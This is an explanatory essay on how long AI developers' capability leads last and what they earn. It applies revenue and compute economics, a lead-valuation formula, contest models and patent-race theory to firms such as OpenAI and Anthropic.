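# How long a lead lasts in AI development races, and what it earns

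## What a capability lead is and how it can pay

A capability lead in artificial intelligence (AI) is the gap between one developer's best model and the best model of any rival. It can be measured in points on a test or in the months a rival needs to close it. A model is a program controlled by billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the program gets good at tasks such as answering questions or writing code. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini; their competitors include Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. These companies spend heavily to get ahead, and they keep spending when a rival leads. Whether they recover the money depends on how long a lead lasts and how much customers will pay the leader during that time.

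Informed people have given very different answers. In early April 2023, Luke Sernau, a senior engineer at Google, circulated an internal memo titled "We have no moat. And neither does OpenAI." Fortune (2023) explained that "moat" is the investor Warren Buffett's term for whatever protects a business from its competitors. Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo a month later in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, adding that it was one employee's opinion and that they did not share it.

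Sernau's argument began with LLaMA, a Meta model whose weights leaked within about a week of its launch. The leak in effect made it an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. Hobbyists and university groups began to fine-tune it, which means training an existing model further on new examples. A technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) stores the changes in a form up to several thousand times smaller, and it cut the price of an improvement to about $100. A Berkeley group spent that much on a model called Koala. When people compared its answers with ChatGPT's, they preferred Koala or had no preference more than half of the time. This is a fairly weak test, because it doesn't show whether Koala could do difficult work. Sernau granted that Google's models were still slightly better. But he thought the gap was closing fast, that secrecy was pointless while researchers kept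 moving between companies, and that nobody would pay for a restricted model once a free one was about as good.

In November 2026 OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). The same month Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at a price that valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. These prices do not refute Sernau, because a valuation is a bet on future profits and can be wrong. Anthropic itself told investors in its prospectus, the document a company must publish before it sells shares, that "the degree of differentiation among advanced AI models may narrow", as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. Shortly before the listing, the software developer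 Lasn restated the case against the company in *Anthropic Has No Moat*. He called its models the best he had used, but wrote that whether a product is good is a separate question from whether the company is protected from competition.

### What a developer sells and what it has to buy

The simplest product is a subscription, which charges a fixed monthly fee to use a chatbot. Most chatbot users pay nothing. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying users in late 2026, or 8.5% of its weekly users, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. To earn money from the rest, OpenAI began showing advertisements in 2026, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called a last resort, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI valued at $1 trillion after record $157 billion funding round*.

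Businesses more often pay by the token, a small unit of text, code or image that a model reads or writes. Their software sends requests to the developer's model and receives answers, and the developer charges for the tokens in both. At a hypothetical price of $2 per million tokens, a firm whose software uses 500 million tokens a month owes $1,000. Anthropic calls this "pay-for-intelligence" and expects it to bring in most of its revenue for the foreseeable future, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

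Developers also build applications around their models, such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which write and edit software on a programmer's instructions. Customers may pay for an application by subscription or by the token, so it gives them another reason to stay more than it adds a new kind of charge. They stay because they get used to a tool that comes with one company's model.

A developer with the best model may still depend on competitors to sell it. Businesses can buy Claude through the accounts they already have with Amazon, Google or Microsoft for cloud computing (renting computers over the internet). The cloud company bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes on the rest. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* put the share of Anthropic's revenue that came this way at 48% in the first half of 2026. All three cloud companies also build or sell rival models.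 They can see Anthropic's prices and terms, and they could steer buyers towards their own products.

A developer's biggest cost is compute, meaning the specialised chips, the data centres that house them and the power they draw. Training compute goes into making a model, and the developer pays for it before the first sale. A training run can take weeks or months, and Anthropic warned in its amended prospectus that any given run may fail, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Serving compute goes into running the finished model for customers, and its cost grows with every token. Developers must also pay to keep the researchers who know how to build the next model, whom rivals are eager to hire. Interfax-Ukraine reported that OpenAI's share awards to its staff, including researchers, came to $2.6 billion in one quarter of 2026.

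Training a model costs the same however much customers use it, so a small change in price can decide whether the model ever pays for itself. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to serve, and sells at $2 per million. Each million tokens sold contributes $1 toward the training cost, so the developer recovers that cost after selling 1,000 trillion tokens. If a rival then releases an equally good model and the price falls to $1.25, the contribution drops to 25 cents and the developer has to sell 4,000 trillion. OpenAI reported in early 2026 that businesses' software was putting more than 15 billion tokens a minute through its models, or roughly 650 trillion a month, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation*. At that volume, the hypothetical model would pay for itself in about six weeks at the higher price and about six months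 at the lower one.

Developers also face a timing risk, because they reserve compute years ahead while their customers commit to much less. Muppidi and Hirsch pointed out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that Anthropic has a contract with Amazon that runs until 2036, yet many of its customers can reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Anthropic can leave a compute contract with SpaceX on 90 days' notice from 2027 on, but where it cannot cancel, it pays whether or not it uses the machines. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in remarks quoted by Hindustan Times that a company that buys compute for tenfold growth a year and gets fivefold growth goes bankrupt.

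### Three kinds of persistence

Persistence is how slowly an advantage fades. Three different advantages are at stake in AI, and each needs its own measurement.

Persistence of capability concerns the models themselves and is usually measured with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that anyone can use to compare developers' models over time. Persistence of market share concerns how much of the industry's users, tokens or spending stays with the same developer. Shares of users, tokens and spending can differ, since a cheap model may handle many tokens for little money. Persistence of profit concerns what is left of revenue after costs. Operating profit, which is revenue minus the cost of running the business, is more useful here than net profit, which can swing for reasons that have little to do with selling AI. For example, most of Anthropic's enormous net loss in the first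 half of 2026 was an accounting charge that arose because the company had become more valuable.

Having the best model, a large market share or a profit does not guarantee either of the other two. Three hypothetical developers, followed over the same two years, illustrate this. Alder has the best model throughout, but most buyers find a cheaper one good enough, so Alder makes 4% of the industry's sales and never recovers what it spends on training. Birch falls behind in the first month but keeps 60% of the market, because its customers have arranged their daily work around its software and dread switching, and because it charges them less than it costs to serve them. As a result, it loses money every quarter. Cedar has a mediocre model and 2% of the market. It sells to hospitals that want a model on their own machines, spends little on training, and earns a modest profit every quarter.

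Sernau predicted in his memo that the gap in quality would close, that customers would drift to free models as a result, and that the money would go with them. Someone who accepts the first prediction can still doubt the other two, since Birch's customers stayed for reasons unrelated to benchmarks. The same caution applies in the other direction to the valuations of 2026, because a developer that is ahead today may stay ahead and still turn out like Alder.

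### What a lead is worth

A short formula makes the role of duration plain. Let m be the extra profit per month that a developer earns because it is ahead, over and above what it would earn as one of the pack. Let h be the chance, each month, that it loses the advantage. Let r be the monthly discount rate, which expresses how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a month later. The lead is then worth

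V = m / (r + h)

To see why, suppose the developer collects m at the end of every month that it began with the advantage. The first payment is certain and is worth m/(1 + r) today. The developer receives the second only if the advantage survived the first month, which has probability 1 − h, so that payment is worth m(1 − h)/(1 + r)² today. Each payment's value today is (1 − h)/(1 + r) times that of the one before, and the endless series adds up to m/(r + h). The sum is the same if the advantage wears away gradually, with the extra profit shrinking by a fraction h each month, rather than ending suddenly when a rival overtakes the developer.

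If m is $100 million, r is close to zero and h is 0.4, the advantage lasts two and a half months on average and the lead is worth $250 million. If h is instead 0.05, the advantage lasts twenty months on average and the lead is worth $2 billion. The monthly profit is the same in both cases, so the eightfold difference comes entirely from duration. A developer that spent $500 million to get ahead would lose half of it in the faster race and get back four times what it spent in the slower one. Discounting has a much smaller effect than duration. At r = 0.01, or about 13% a year, the two values fall to $244 million and $1.67 billion.

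Analysts often give a half-life instead, the time after which a lead has an even chance of being gone. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) put the half-life of a lead on benchmarks at six to twelve months, which corresponds to an h of about 0.11 to 0.06. At the same $100 million a month, the lead would be worth roughly $0.9 billion with the shorter half-life and $1.8 billion with the longer one.

PitchBook's analysts went on to argue that switching costs, meaning what a customer loses in money, time or quality by changing supplier, do not fade on the same schedule. If they are right, h has one value for a developer's monthly chance of losing its place on the benchmarks and another for its chance of losing the customers it won there, and profit depends on keeping the customers. Suppose $40 million of the monthly $100 million comes from buyers who constantly reconsider their choice, with h at 0.4,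 and $60 million from buyers who are slow to move, with h at 0.05. The first group is worth $100 million in total and the second $1.2 billion, so nearly all the value of this lead comes from customers who will mostly still be there when the lead has gone. A developer that nobody has overtaken may also lose customers because something cheaper has become good enough for them, in which case h is higher for customers than for benchmark position.

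The formula gives the value of a single lead, but a developer hopes for a series of them. The blogger Nicolas (2026) uses this to defend the valuations in *The moat is moot*. He concedes that any one model soon becomes a commodity, but argues that by then the same company has released the next one, and that buyers pay extra for whichever model is ahead. That may well be how the business works, but the developer has to keep investing to regain the lead. For example, a developer might be ahead half of the time and earn an extra $100 million in each month that it leads, which averages $50 million a month. If it can lead that often only by training a new $200 million model every four months, training also costs an average of $50 million a month and uses up all the extra earnings.

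The value of h depends partly on what rivals do, and a large m gives them a reason to do more.

### What could lengthen or shorten a lead

Several forces could keep h low. A developer with more customers spreads the cost of training over more sales. It may also collect more data on what people ask for and where the model fails, which could help with the next model, although Lasn doubts that one customer's use of Claude makes it any better for another. Switching costs help keep customers, especially when a developer's tools have become part of how a company tests and releases its software. Capital buys compute, and Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, regards access to it as a major moat. The most far-reaching possibility is that AI speeds up AI research, so that the best model helps its owner build a better one; thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads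 this as the core of Anthropic's business plan. Other forces raise h. Rivals benefit from spillovers, which are knowledge that one firm produces and others then use, through published papers and researchers who change jobs. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. In 2023, for example, a group of universities built a model called Vicuna with the help of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. Cheaper algorithms such as LoRA let a follower reach a given level for much less than the leader paid. Rivals can also outspend the leader, and Anthropic competes for compute with far richer companies. Some of these forces can either prolong or shorten a lead. The effect of capital depends on whether the leader or the follower has more of it, and AI that speeds up research will do little for the leader if its rivals have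 models nearly as good.

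## Contests in which rank decides the prize

Part of what a leading AI developer earns comes from being ahead of its rivals, whatever level of capability it has reached. Economists call this a rank-based prize and the competition for it a contest. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* gives lawsuits, lobbying, sport and patent races as examples. In all of them the losers don't get back what they spent, so competitors can together spend as much as the prize is worth. The share of the prize's value that they spend is called the rate of rent dissipation, where "rent" means earnings beyond what a firm needs to stay in business.

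*Strategy in Contests* (Konrad, 2007) introduces the subject through three basic models, and *A Survey of Experimental Research on Contests, All-Pay Auctions and Tournaments* (Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta, 2014) reviews the experiments that test them on human subjects. The models differ mainly in how reliably the competitor who spends the most wins, which has a large effect on how much of the prize the competitors keep.

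### The Tullock contest

Gordon Tullock argued in 1967 that economists underestimated the cost of monopolies because they ignored what firms spend on becoming monopolists. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, faced 600 lawsuits over his telephone patent, as *An Introduction to Contests* recounts. Tullock thought that struggles like this eat up most of the profit that a monopoly brings. In 1980 he added a contest success function, a formula that turns each competitor's effort into a probability of winning. In its simplest version every dollar works like a lottery ticket. If a developer spends x and its rivals together spend R, its chance of winning is

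p = x / (x + R)

A developer that spends $60 million against a rival's $40 million therefore wins 60% of the time.

Suppose n equally strong developers compete for a prize worth V. Each expects to make V·x/(x + R) − x. An extra dollar raises its chance of winning by R/(x + R)², so it goes on spending until V·R/(x + R)² has fallen to 1, where the last dollar just pays for itself. In equilibrium, meaning a set of choices that nobody wants to change given what the others are doing, identical developers spend the same amount. R is then (n − 1)x, x + R is nx, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)/(n²x) = 1, or

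x = (n − 1)V / n²

Two developers competing for a prize each spend a quarter of its value, or half in total. Four spend three sixteenths each, or three quarters in total, and ten spend nine tenths in total. Each developer spends less as the field grows, but total spending rises, which leaves less to share. If the prize is $1 billion, each developer can expect to keep $250 million when there are two, $62.5 million when there are four and $10 million when there are ten.

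The formula takes the number of rivals as given, which *Efficient rents 2 free entry and efficient rent seeking* criticises as leaving the problem half solved. If anyone can join, the number of rivals depends on the cost of entry. Suppose each developer must pay $10 million to enter the contest for $1 billion. New rivals keep arriving until there are ten, because an eleventh could not expect to earn back its entry fee. Each of the ten then pays $10 million to enter and $90 million to compete for a one-in-ten chance of $1 billion, so on average they make nothing. Cornes and Hartley (2001), in *Asymmetric Contests with General Technologies*, found that total spending also approaches the value of the prize in large contests between unequal rivals, under fairly mild conditions on how spending turns into results.

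Small contests between unequal rivals are less wasteful. Suppose that being ahead is worth $120 million to a strong firm and $80 million to a weak one, perhaps because the strong firm has more customers to sell the better model to. The difference can also represent skill because, as Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1996) pointed out in *The all-pay auction with complete information*, a firm that gets less out of each dollar behaves just like one that values the prize less. Both firms again spend until the last dollar pays for itself, so their spending is proportional to what the prize is worth to them, a ratio of three to two. The strong firm spends $28.8 million, the weak firm spends $19.2 million, and the strong firm wins 60% of the time. After subtracting its spending, the strong firm expects to make $43.2 million. The weak firm expects to make $12.8 million, even though it will probably lose.

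Tullock's general formula can give luck a smaller part than it has in a lottery. It raises each firm's spending to a power r before comparing the amounts. A firm that spends $60 million against a rival's $40 million wins 60% of the time when r is 1, 69% when r is 2 and 88% when r is 5. Up to a point, equal rivals spend r times as much as they would in the lottery, so when r is 2, two rivals together spend as much as the prize is worth.

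### The all-pay auction

As r grows without limit, the bigger spender becomes certain to win. The contest is then an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays its bid but only the highest bidder wins the prize. An AI market would work like this if more spending always produced a better model and customers always bought the best one.

Neither firm can settle on a fixed amount. If the strong firm always spent $50 million, the weak firm would spend slightly more and win. The strong firm would then raise its spending, and the two would keep outbidding each other until the weak firm reached $80 million and gave up. But if the weak firm spends nothing, the strong firm needs to spend almost nothing, which gives the weak firm a reason to come back in. In the only equilibrium, both firms choose their spending at random. Baye and colleagues credit this solution to Hillman and Riley, whose 1989 paper,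 *Politically Contestable Rents and Transfers*, studies contests between lobbyists who value the prize differently. The strong firm picks an amount between zero and $80 million, with every amount equally likely, and so spends $40 million on average. The weak firm stays out a third of the time and otherwise picks in the same way, so it spends $26.7 million on average. The strong firm wins whenever the weak firm stays out and half the time when it doesn't, which is two-thirds of the time overall.

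| | Tullock lottery | All-pay auction |
|---|---|---|
| Strong firm's average spending | $28.8 million | $40 million |
| Weak firm's average spending | $19.2 million | $26.7 million |
| Strong firm's chance of winning | 60% | 67% |
| Strong firm's expected profit | $43.2 million | $40 million |
| Weak firm's expected profit | $12.8 million | $0 |

The weak firm's profit disappears in the all-pay auction because a small bid no longer buys a chance worth more than it costs. In the lottery, when the strong firm spends $28.8 million, the weak firm's first million buys a 3.4% chance of $80 million, which is worth $2.7 million. In the all-pay auction, a bid of $1 million wins only if the strong firm has spent less than that, which happens one time in eighty. The chance is therefore worth exactly $1 million, and every larger bid up to $80 million also buys a chance worth exactly what it costs. If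 the strong firm made small bids more often, the weak firm could earn a profit and would never stay out, so the strong firm's small bids would almost never win.

The strong firm wins more often after the change, but it also has to spend more, and its profit falls slightly. It still earns $40 million because it can guarantee the prize by spending slightly over $80 million, which is more than the weak firm could ever justify. Baye and colleagues proved that equal rivals together spend the entire value of the prize on average, whether there are two of them or ten. In the lottery, two equal rivals would together have kept half of that value.

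If three or more firms all value the prize differently, only the two that value it most have reason to spend anything. Hillman and Riley used this to explain why so few groups lobby for any given political favour, and why they spend so little relative to its value. Several equally strong challengers may all compete against one stronger firm, but none of them can expect a profit. AI doesn't look much like this, since Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and several Chinese firms all keep spending. It seems more likely that coming third or fourth earns something, or that luck gives the weaker firms a real chance of coming first, though some of them may be making a mistake.

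### The Lazear–Rosen tournament

The effect of luck is easiest to see in an economic model of salaries. Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, noted that a vice-president's pay may triple on the day he becomes president of the company, although his ability can hardly have tripled that day. They explained the president's salary as a prize that makes everyone below him work harder to get it. In the basic model, two workers choose how much effort to make, and chance then raises or lowers each one's output. The worker with the higher output receives W₁ and the other receives W₂, no matter how large the difference in output is.

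Each worker chooses an effort μ, which costs C(μ), and stops when

C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

C′(μ) is the cost of the last unit of effort. The right-hand side is the expected gain from that unit, which is the gap between the two prizes times how much the unit raises the chance of winning. For equal rivals, the chance rises by g(0), the probability density of a tie in luck. Extra effort changes the result only when luck would otherwise have left the two nearly level, and g(0) measures how likely that is.

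For example, two AI developers might be deciding how many points to add to their models' benchmark scores, when the leader will earn $100 million more than the follower. Luck can shift the gap between their scores by up to 10 points in either direction, with every value equally likely. One more point then raises a developer's chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth $5 million. If adding x points costs x²/4 million dollars, the last point costs x/2 million dollars, so each developer adds 10 points and spends $25 million. If luck can instead shift the gap by up to 20 points in either direction, an extra point is worth only $2.5 million, so each developer adds 5 points and spends $6.25 million. Each still wins half of the time but spends $18.75 million less.

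When luck plays a larger part in the ranking, competitors spend less and keep more of the prize. In AI development, luck has at least two sources: a training run may fail however much it cost, and buyers often disagree about which of two good models is better. Better benchmarks and more discerning customers would reduce some of that disagreement, which would help whoever has the best model at the time but also push everyone to spend more. If luck matters too little, the contest model no longer has an equilibrium in which rivals choose fixed amounts of effort. As luck disappears, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, as Baye and colleagues noted.

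Only the gap between the prizes affects effort. If the winner and the loser both received another $50 million, neither developer would add any points, although more developers might enter. If only the loser received it, the gap would halve and so would the number of points. Lazear and Rosen regarded tournaments as efficient because competition for workers leads employers to set a gap that produces the right amount of effort. In the AI market, the gap depends on what customers will pay for the best model rather than on anyone's choice, and it can easily attract more investment than the resulting improvement is worth. Even then, customers still get the extra points, which rent dissipation leaves out because it measures only what the developers lose.

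### Contests with many rounds

AI developers compete again with every release. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (Deng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies two players who fight a series of battles, with a single prize for whoever wins the series. Suppose two equally strong firms compete in a best-of-three series for $100 million, and each battle is a Tullock lottery.

If each firm has won once, the third battle is an ordinary contest for $100 million, in which each firm spends $25 million and expects a net gain of $25 million. If firm A has won the first battle, winning the second is worth $75 million to A, because it would receive the full $100 million instead of the $25 million it expects from a third battle. Winning the second is worth only $25 million to firm B, because B would still have to fight the third. A therefore spends $14.1 million on the second battle, B spends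 $4.7 million, and A wins it 75% of the time. Including the times A loses the second battle but wins the third, A takes the series 87.5% of the time.

The firms were equal at the start, and A may have won the first battle by luck. But B's expected profit has fallen from $18 million to $1.6 million, so it largely gives up. A can then spend less too, and the two firms' combined spending drops from $32.8 million in the first battle to $18.8 million in the second. Economists call this the discouragement effect. According to Deng and colleagues, Klumpp and Polborn used it in 2006 to explain why the early New Hampshire primary matters so much in American presidential elections. Over the whole series, the firms spend 64% of the prize on average. That is more than the 50% they would spend in a single lottery, but much less than three separate battles might suggest.

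Smaller prizes along the way give the follower a reason to keep competing. Suppose that each battle also pays its winner $20 million. B's stake in the second battle doubles to $50 million, because a win would bring $20 million at once and a place in a decider that is now worth $30 million. B spends $11.5 million instead of $4.7 million, and its chance of winning the battle rises from 25% to 36%. Revenue from each new model is a prize of this kind, so a developer that has fallen behind can still hope to earn something from its next release, even if it no longer expects to win in the long run.

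Prizes for finishing second weaken competition between the top two firms, as the tournament model showed, but give firms further down a reason to compete. In an all-pay auction with one prize, only the strongest firm expects a profit. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions with Two Heterogeneous Prizes* explains that with several identical prizes, as many firms expect a profit as there are prizes. Suppose there are two identical prizes, and three firms value a prize at $120 million, $80 million and $60 million. The third firm will never spend more than $60 million, so either of the others can guarantee itself a prize by spending slightly more than that. The strongest firm can therefore count on a profit of about $60 million and the second on about $20 million, whereas with a single prize the second firm would expect no profit.

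Longer contests give spending more time to accumulate, but Deng and colleagues found that whether it uses up the whole prize depends on how easily a player can lose its lead. In a tug-of-war, the winner is the first to get a certain number of victories ahead. Once one player is far enough in front, the other stops trying, even if the finish is still a long way off. Total spending stays below a fixed fraction of the prize, however large the required lead, because an early victory counts for the rest of the contest. A win followed by a loss leaves the players where a loss followed by a win would, so a player who falls behind at the start has to make up the same ground later.

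The result reverses when the prize goes to the first player to win a certain number of battles in a row. A single loss wipes out the leader's streak, so the follower always has a chance of winning. As the required streak gets longer, the current leader's chance of eventually winning approaches one half, and total spending approaches the full value of the prize. Deng and colleagues proved that spending comes close to the full value only if dominance is transient, meaning that before the contest ends, each player in turn must almost certainly reach a position worth next to nothing. They give the example of a tug-of-war in which chance may send both players back to the start after any battle.

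A short lead in AI earns less than a long one. In the multi-battle models, a short lead also fails to discourage rivals, so developers may spend more competing for a less valuable lead. A long lead earns more and discourages rivals. These models don't match AI development exactly, because their players receive nothing until the series is over, while an AI developer earns money for as long as it is ahead and perhaps afterwards.

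### How well the models fit AI developers

Some of the assumptions fit AI development well. Developers pay for training before they know how good the model will be, and a developer that comes second doesn't get its money back. Public leaderboards rank the results, and economists have begun to model them as contests. The all-pay auction's assumption that every firm knows exactly what the prize is worth to every other firm is less realistic. The contest models also leave out three features of the AI business that change the calculations.

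The prize can grow as developers invest more, because better models attract customers who would not have bought the old ones. *An Introduction to Contests* mentions such prizes but leaves them aside. Suppose that two equal rivals in a Tullock lottery compete for $100 million, and that each dollar they spend adds 50 cents to the prize. On average, a firm gets back 50 cents of every dollar it spends through the larger prize, so it spends twice as much as it would for a fixed prize. Together the rivals spend $100 million instead of $50 million, and the prize grows to $150 million. That leaves them $50 million between them, the same as if the prize had been fixed. Market growth therefore benefits AI developers only to the extent that it exceeds the growth in their spending.

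Second place also earns money in AI. One way to allow for this is to treat the contest success function as giving each firm's share of the market, so that a firm gets 40% of sales rather than a 40% chance of winning them all. The algebra and the amount that firms spend stay the same. But a firm that gets 40% of the market every year can pay its bills, while one that has a 40% chance of everything may go bankrupt before it wins. *An Introduction to Contests* notes that, for this reason, the two readings can give different results when a contest lasts several periods. A developer that borrows heavily to reach first place runs this risk of bankruptcy even if its industry as a whole has a steady income.

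Finally, much of the spending buys assets that remain useful after the contest. A developer that loses still owns its chips and employs researchers who have learned how to train a large model, whereas a lobbyist who loses recovers nothing. If 40 cents of every dollar survive as useful assets, two equal rivals competing for $100 million will spend $83 million in total rather than $50 million, although their net loss is the same. Comparing total investment with the value of the prize therefore overstates how much the developers waste.

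Lasting assets also link one contest to the next. In *Contests with investment*, Münster (2006) let two players invest in lowering their costs before an all-pay auction. When one player could move first, it always invested enough to stop the other from investing at all. An early leader in AI might try the same by building data centres on a scale that nobody else wants to match, though it would struggle against richer rivals.

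## Patent races and the value of a head start

A head start is worth more than the time it saves if it leads rivals to give up. Economists have mostly studied this possibility through patent races, in which the first firm to make a discovery gains exclusive rights to it. Their models range from ones in which a rival quits if it starts a day late to ones in which no firm can ever get ahead.

### Races without memory

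In the simplest models of patent races, which economists call memoryless, no firm gets ahead because past research doesn't count. A firm's chance of making the discovery at any moment depends only on how fast it chooses to work. A firm working at a rate of 0.5 expected discoveries a year would take two years on average if it had no rivals. If it has already searched for two years without success, it still needs two more on average, the same as a firm that has just started.

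Let x be the firm's speed, a the combined speed of its rivals, V the value of the patent and r the yearly discount rate. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, assumed that the firm commits its whole research budget, c(x), at the start. It then expects to make

xV / (r + x + a) − c(x)

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, assumed instead that the firm pays c(x) a year until somebody makes the discovery. Leaving out any fixed entry cost, it expects to make

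(xV − c(x)) / (r + x + a)

*Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985) explains that the timing of payment changes how firms respond to competition. In Loury's race, each firm does less research when more rivals enter, although total research rises. The same happens in the Tullock lottery, which has the same formula as Loury's race if r is zero and cost is proportional to speed. In Lee and Wilde's race, each firm works faster when more rivals enter, because a firm that makes the discovery gains the prize but gives up its place in the race, and that place is worth less when there are more rivals.

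Suppose the patent is worth $600 million, working at speed x costs $400x² million a year, and firms ignore discounting. With two firms in Lee and Wilde's race, each works at a speed of 0.5 and spends $100 million a year. The race lasts a year on average, so each firm expects to spend $100 million in total. With four firms, each spends $165 million a year, but the race lasts less than five months on average, so each expects to spend $64 million in total. Their expected combined spending still rises, from $200 million to $257 million.

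Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, objected that a memoryless race, in which past research doesn't improve a firm's chances, isn't really a race, since no firm can ever pull ahead. The patent can still be worth more to one firm than to another, though, and economists have argued about whether that difference favours the firm already in the market.

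### What an incumbent will pay to keep its market

In 1982 Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a monopolist and a newcomer that can enter the market only by winning a patent. Suppose the monopolist earns 100 alone, but each firm would earn 40 if they competed, because competition lowers prices. The newcomer will pay up to 40 for the patent. The monopolist will pay up to 60, because it would keep 100 instead of 40. Gilbert and Newbery treated the race as an auction, which the monopolist wins by paying slightly over 40. It may then leave the invention unused, since it can profit from the patent just by keeping the newcomer out.

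Salant (1982) replied in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that this result depends on firms being unable to sell their patents. If the newcomer won and sold its patent to the incumbent, both would gain from any price between 40 and 60. The market would remain a monopoly whichever firm did the research, and the better researcher would win the race. Vickers showed that if several different inventions would each let the newcomer in, the incumbent must outbid the newcomer for every one of them. Two patents would cost it 80, more than the 60 it is trying to protect.

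Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, reached the opposite conclusion from Gilbert and Newbery. In her model, nobody knows when the discovery will come, and the incumbent spends less on research than the challenger and usually loses the patent.

Which of the two results holds depends on whether the incumbent can time its success. If everyone knows when the newcomer would make the discovery, the incumbent can wait until just before that date, when winning is worth the full difference between 100 and 40. If the date is uncertain, the incumbent has to pay for research while the threat may still be remote. Suppose the newcomer works at a speed of 0.05 a year and the discount rate is 10%. An incumbent that does no research can expect profits worth 80, because it will probably keep its monopoly for many years, so winning the patent today would gain it only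 20. The newcomer would gain at least 27, which is the patent's value of 40 minus the most it could expect from winning later.

If the newcomer is faster, the incumbent instead has more to gain from winning. At a speed of 1 a year, the incumbent's profits without research are worth about 45, so winning today would gain it about 55, while the newcomer would gain at most 40. The incumbent's incentive is weakest when the threat is distant or when the invention would make its existing product worthless. In the second case, both firms would earn the same from the new product, but the incumbent would be replacing its existing profits.

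Gilbert and Newbery answered that the disagreement came from the order in which firms move and had little to do with uncertainty. Order matters when both firms lose whatever they spend. If the incumbent moves first, it must spend 40 to keep the newcomer out. If the newcomer moves first, it spends nothing because it knows the incumbent would outspend it, and the incumbent then wins for almost nothing. Vickers concluded that no order is entirely satisfactory in a model where each firm decides only once, at the start. Firms in a real race can watch each other and change their minds.

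### When a small head start ends the race

In one example from Fudenberg and colleagues, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on the project, and money can't speed this up. A single firm would make a profit, but two firms would both expect a loss if they raced to the end. A follower that starts a day late therefore drops out immediately, even though it would have had almost an even chance of winning if it had stayed in.

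As the firms gain experience, their prospects improve, and eventually the leader knows enough to carry on whatever its rival does. The follower, slightly behind, would still lose money by continuing at that point and would have to quit. Since it can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for the earlier research. Fudenberg and colleagues call this ε-preemption, after the Greek letter mathematicians use for a tiny quantity. It requires a market too small for two firms to race to the end, because otherwise the follower would stay in.

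It also requires that the follower can't overtake the leader in experience. Suppose a firm must make a preliminary invention before it can start on the final product. The follower may be lucky and make the preliminary invention first. It has then leapfrogged the leader, passing it in one step without first drawing level, and the leader may be the one that quits. This possibility can keep both firms in the race until one makes the preliminary invention, even though the market can't support both to the end.

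Hidden progress also keeps followers in the race. In another of the examples, research involves no luck, and the first firm to complete a set number of steps wins. In each round, a firm can take one step, or two steps at more than double the cost, and it learns its rival's choice only afterwards. Suppose the patent is worth $100 million, a single step costs $5 million and a double step costs $20 million. Two firms that are level with four steps to go will both take double steps. Each spends $40 million for an even chance of the patent, so together they spend 80% of its value. A firm with no rival would take four single steps for $20 million.

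Suppose the leader has one step left and the follower has two. If the leader were certain to take a single step, the follower would take a double step and force a tie, which gives each an even chance of the patent. If the leader were certain to take a double step, the follower would quit, and the leader would have spent $15 million more than necessary. Each firm therefore has to be unpredictable. The leader takes a double step 60% of the time, and the follower quits 70% of the time. The follower wins only 6% of the time, and its expected profit is zero.

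A follower that is two steps behind always quits. The leader will take at least one step in the next round, so the follower can't draw level and would be paying for a position that is still worth nothing. A more valuable patent doesn't change this, although it makes a follower that is one step behind more willing to continue. If the firms learn of each other's progress twice as often, the follower gives up at half the distance, and if they learn of it instantly, the follower quits as soon as it is behind at all.

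### How effort changes with the gap

Followers can also slow down without quitting. Vickers describes a model he built with Christopher Harris in which firms choose how much effort to make and respond to each other's moves, again without any luck in research. One firm usually ends up proceeding as though its rival didn't exist. This can be the firm that starts behind, if it values the patent more, is more patient or does research more efficiently. An incumbent that needs only to stop its rival from winning has a further advantage.

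Luck makes the race less one-sided. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1985) extended Lee and Wilde's race to two equally difficult stages, and each firm knows when the other has completed the first. With the $600 million prize and the costs from the earlier example, the firms behave as follows.

| Position | A's yearly spending | B's yearly spending | A's expected profit from here | B's expected profit from here |
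|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither has completed a stage | $29 million | $29 million | $157 million | $157 million |
| Only A has completed the first stage | $32 million | $14 million | $372 million | $50 million |
| Both have completed the first stage | $100 million | $100 million | $200 million | $200 million |

Once A is ahead, it spends more than twice as much as B and wins the patent 80% of the time. If B catches up, both firms spend far more. A's expected profit falls to $200 million, so the final discovery would now gain it $400 million, compared with $228 million when it was ahead. B also has more to gain than it did from completing the first stage, which was worth only $150 million to it. Grossman and Shapiro proved that in their model the leader always outspends the follower and that both speed up when they draw level.

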